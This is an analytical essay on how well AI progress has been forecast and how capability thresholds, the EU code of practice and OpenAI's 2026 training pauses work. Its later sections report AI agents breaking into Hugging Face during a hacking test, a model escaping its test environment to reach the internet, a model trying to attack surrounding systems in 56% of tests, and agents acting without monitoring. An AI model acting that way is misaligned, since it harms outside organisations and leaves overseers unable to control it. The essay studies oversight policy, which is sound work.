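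The tournament results can also be used to directly test the inference from surprise to danger. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If accurate forecasters had consistently given high estimates of existential risk, that would have been a reason to worry more. The 38 questions give no sign of a link between foresight about AI and views on AI risk, but one could still exist, because accuracy here covers topics from bioweapons to hydrogen prices.

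### Fifteen programming problems

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month. In November and December 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

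The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress. AI took weeks to reach a level the experts had expected in five years. The problem set changes over time and later versions may be harder, but the institute says the forecasting question will resolve at 33% or more regardless.

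A note under the post makes this result look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had solved.

With so few problems, luck matters. Suppose a model has a 14% chance of solving each one. The chance that it solves at least five is

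$$P(X\ge 5)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{15}{k}\,0.14^{k}\,0.86^{15-k}\approx 0.05$$

One model in twenty would do that well by luck, and the best of several models is even more likely to have been lucky. The experts got the question wrong and probably underrated the models too, but they may have underrated them by much less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

### Forecasts of longer tasks and of AGI

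A later survey had the same problem. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. On 20 April 2026, the record for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

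The experts' expected rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Yet the median expert did not give even odds of reaching eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes one and a quarter doublings, which over three or four years is one every two and a half to three years. As a group, the experts expected progress to become four or five times slower after 2026. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert held both views, and progress could also slow down. But extrapolating the pace the experts expected for 2026 would have put the eight-hour mark in 2027.

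Forecasts of AGI are harder to check. The panel's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. People often quote that date without its condition. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century and interpolate between the panel's 2050 and 2065 figures, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

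The wording of a forecasting question affects what its answers mean. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after a reader objected to how it had presented one set of answers. The question had asked what share of panelists would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for events. Someone who expects 25% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" may think the chance of rapid progress is higher or lower than 25%.

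The experts' wider views had changed only a little. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Metaculus forecasters had moved much further in the few days after the Fan Hui news, but that news nearly settled their question, which no single test score can do for a question about AI's impact by 2040.

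### A forecast that moved later

AI forecasts have also moved to later dates. In August 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus for "weakly general AI" was April 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028.

Some of that delay is automatic, as it was in the repeated surveys of machine-learning researchers. If the forecasters had thought the event equally likely in any month, their median would have stayed 20 months ahead, moving 11 months later over those 11 months. It moved 16 months later, so the expected wait grew from 20 months to 25. The forecasters became slightly more pessimistic during a year in which test scores kept beating expert forecasts.

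This was a revision rather than a surprise, because April 2027 had not yet arrived and the forecasters had given a 50% chance to later dates from the start. It suggests that people can underestimate the next test score and still predict general ability too early.

### Rules that don't need a date

A safety rule that takes effect on a fixed date fails if the forecast behind the date is wrong. Companies have instead tied precautions to what a model can do. By November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had written frameworks for managing serious risks, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). These frameworks usually set a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards.

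OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework has two such levels for hacking. Both definitions refer to *zero-day* exploits, attacks through flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| High | Develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |
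| Critical | Find and develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal |

The company has to notice when a model reaches a capability level, but nobody has to predict when that will happen. Noticing is easier than predicting, but still hard. As a further precaution, before any model had reached High, the first level, OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach it. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and the first Critical one followed about seven months later.

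Noticing in time depends on how often the company tests. Suppose the length of task a model can handle doubles every $D$ months and the developer tests every $T$ months. Between two tests, the length can grow by a factor of

$$m=2^{T/D}$$

To avoid crossing a threshold unnoticed, the developer has to act as soon as a test result reaches $1/m$ of that threshold. The figures below use a threshold of eight-hour tasks, chosen only for illustration.

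| Doubling time | Act at, if testing every six months | Act at, if testing every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.4 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 2 months | 1 hour | 2.8 hours |

The developer no longer needs to forecast the date, but it still needs to forecast the pace of progress, which the panel's experts appear to have misjudged. A developer that tests every six months and expects a doubling time of seven months will let a model continue if it measures just under 4.4 hours. If the real doubling time is four months, the model will be at 12.5 hours by the next test, well over the threshold.

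Testing after a set increase in training compute, say fourfold, deals with one cause of faster progress, because the tests come closer together when a company suddenly spends more, as Google did on Go. But improvements that need no training don't trigger a test. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings in the harness, and a rule based only on training compute would not have required a new test.

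### Forecasting duties in the EU code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way to show compliance. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that signs has to:

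- define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached
- estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far
- run lighter tests throughout a model's life at trigger points of its own choosing, which can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, computing power in use, or the tools and access the model has
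- leave a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable
- send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a better model is less than a month away

The second duty makes forecasting a formal part of safety policy. A company can give its estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or joint work with other companies, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. If it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures before it proceeds. The listed measures include keeping the model off the market.

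The rule on safety margins comes closest to requiring companies to learn from surprises. The margin must allow for improvements after the test, for tests that failed to draw out everything a model can do, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose earlier assessments missed something important should therefore leave a larger margin next time, but the code doesn't specify how much larger. It also gives no numbers for the trigger points, so two companies could follow very different schedules and both comply.

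Companies must estimate dates, but they don't have to score their old estimates. They give their full frameworks to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The 2.3% forecast for the olympiad is informative because the institute published it next to the outcome. The AI Office would have to compare the companies' own timelines with the outcomes.

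The experts who led the drafting doubted that the office had the staff to follow the frontier of AI development. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that this was "nobody's job" there and asked for a technical foresight unit. The US government's advisers had similarly asked a subcommittee in 2016 to watch for milestones. The drafters also had doubts about the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which is presumed for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

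Competition gives companies a reason to relax any threshold. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead because a rival has already released something unsafe. If every company applied its clause freely, the least careful developer would in effect set the threshold for all of them. The AI Office told the code's signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

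### Before the harm or after it

The European Commission explicitly invokes the precautionary principle in its code, asking companies to consider where current trends lead when data are too poor for a full assessment. The alternative of making rules only after AI has done demonstrable harm has considerable merit, because the forecasts on which precaution relies have been wrong in both directions. Rodney Brooks's objection to early safety work, that nobody can say anything sensible about distant threats, applies equally to early rules.

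Precaution also has definite drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in 2026 uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards on OpenAI's newest model can slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

Whether those costs are worth paying depends on three quantities. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, $L$ the loss that precautions would prevent if it does, and $C$ their cost. Acting early makes sense when

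$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

If the preventable loss $L$ is a hundred times the cost of preparing, a 1% chance of the event is enough to justify preparing. A forecast of 2.3%, like the superforecasters' for the olympiad, would then be a reason to prepare even though the forecaster thinks the event very unlikely. People who expect $L$ to be small, or easy for society to repair, will reasonably wait.

### What stopped work at OpenAI in 2026

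OpenAI interrupted its work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026 and published its reasons, so its statements are evidence of what prompts such decisions in practice. The first interruption followed a July incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | The reason it gave |
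|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | The incident, the possible Critical level of its model Astra, and rapid internal progress |
| 7 August | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | It could not rule out the Critical level |
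| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | It wanted tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment first |
| 1 September | Announced limits on access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | Astra had met the Critical threshold |
| About 20 September to 1 October | Paused training of its most capable models | A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access |

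The decision of 7 August is the clearest case of a threshold triggering action. OpenAI reports in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that test results from the previous few days and expert assessments meant it could not rule out the Critical level. It acted on that doubt, and nobody outside the company had been hurt when the restrictions began. Proof took another 25 days. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the company worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

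The two-week training pause had more than one stated reason. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, tied it to the escape of an unreleased model from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and Astra's possible Critical level, "combined with rapid progress in our internal research". The statement of 1 September describes the pause only as coming "after" the incident. Neither gives the date it began. If the pause started before the August test results, the threshold can't have triggered it, though it may have prolonged it.

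The September pause is simpler. OpenAI attributed it to a single incident, and no threshold came into it.

OpenAI never gave surprise by itself as its reason. The remark about rapid progress comes closest, but rapid progress can be expected, and the company did not claim to have been caught out. The stated reason may not be the real one, since a company looks more responsible when it follows a written policy than when it admits to being startled, and the test results of early August may well have startled people at OpenAI. If they did, the surprise led to action through a threshold that the company had written down beforehand.

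OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level, but it stopped work across its most advanced models after both the July break-in and the September escape. The July attack also revealed a risk that the thresholds had missed, because agents not designated as Critical were capable enough to break into another company. Astra, the first model with that designation, took no part. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. The weakness was in its research environment, where OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring did not cover every run that used tools, and better forecasts of ability would not have closed that gap.

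This partly supports the people who want rules to follow demonstrated harm. OpenAI learned from the break-in at Hugging Face where its precautions were weak, and it developed a new kind of test as a result. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. Going by OpenAI's account, nobody had run this test before the break-in.

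### What OpenAI found when it looked

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

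That is the company's own judgment, and outside checks have been less reassuring. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the review found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

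Since July, OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past actions, and it has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Many of those incidents may have caused no damage. But the company was still finding them months after the Hugging Face attack, which is a problem for any rule that waits for demonstrated harm. The harm anyone can demonstrate depends on how hard the developer has looked, and OpenAI began this review only after one incident had become impossible to ignore.
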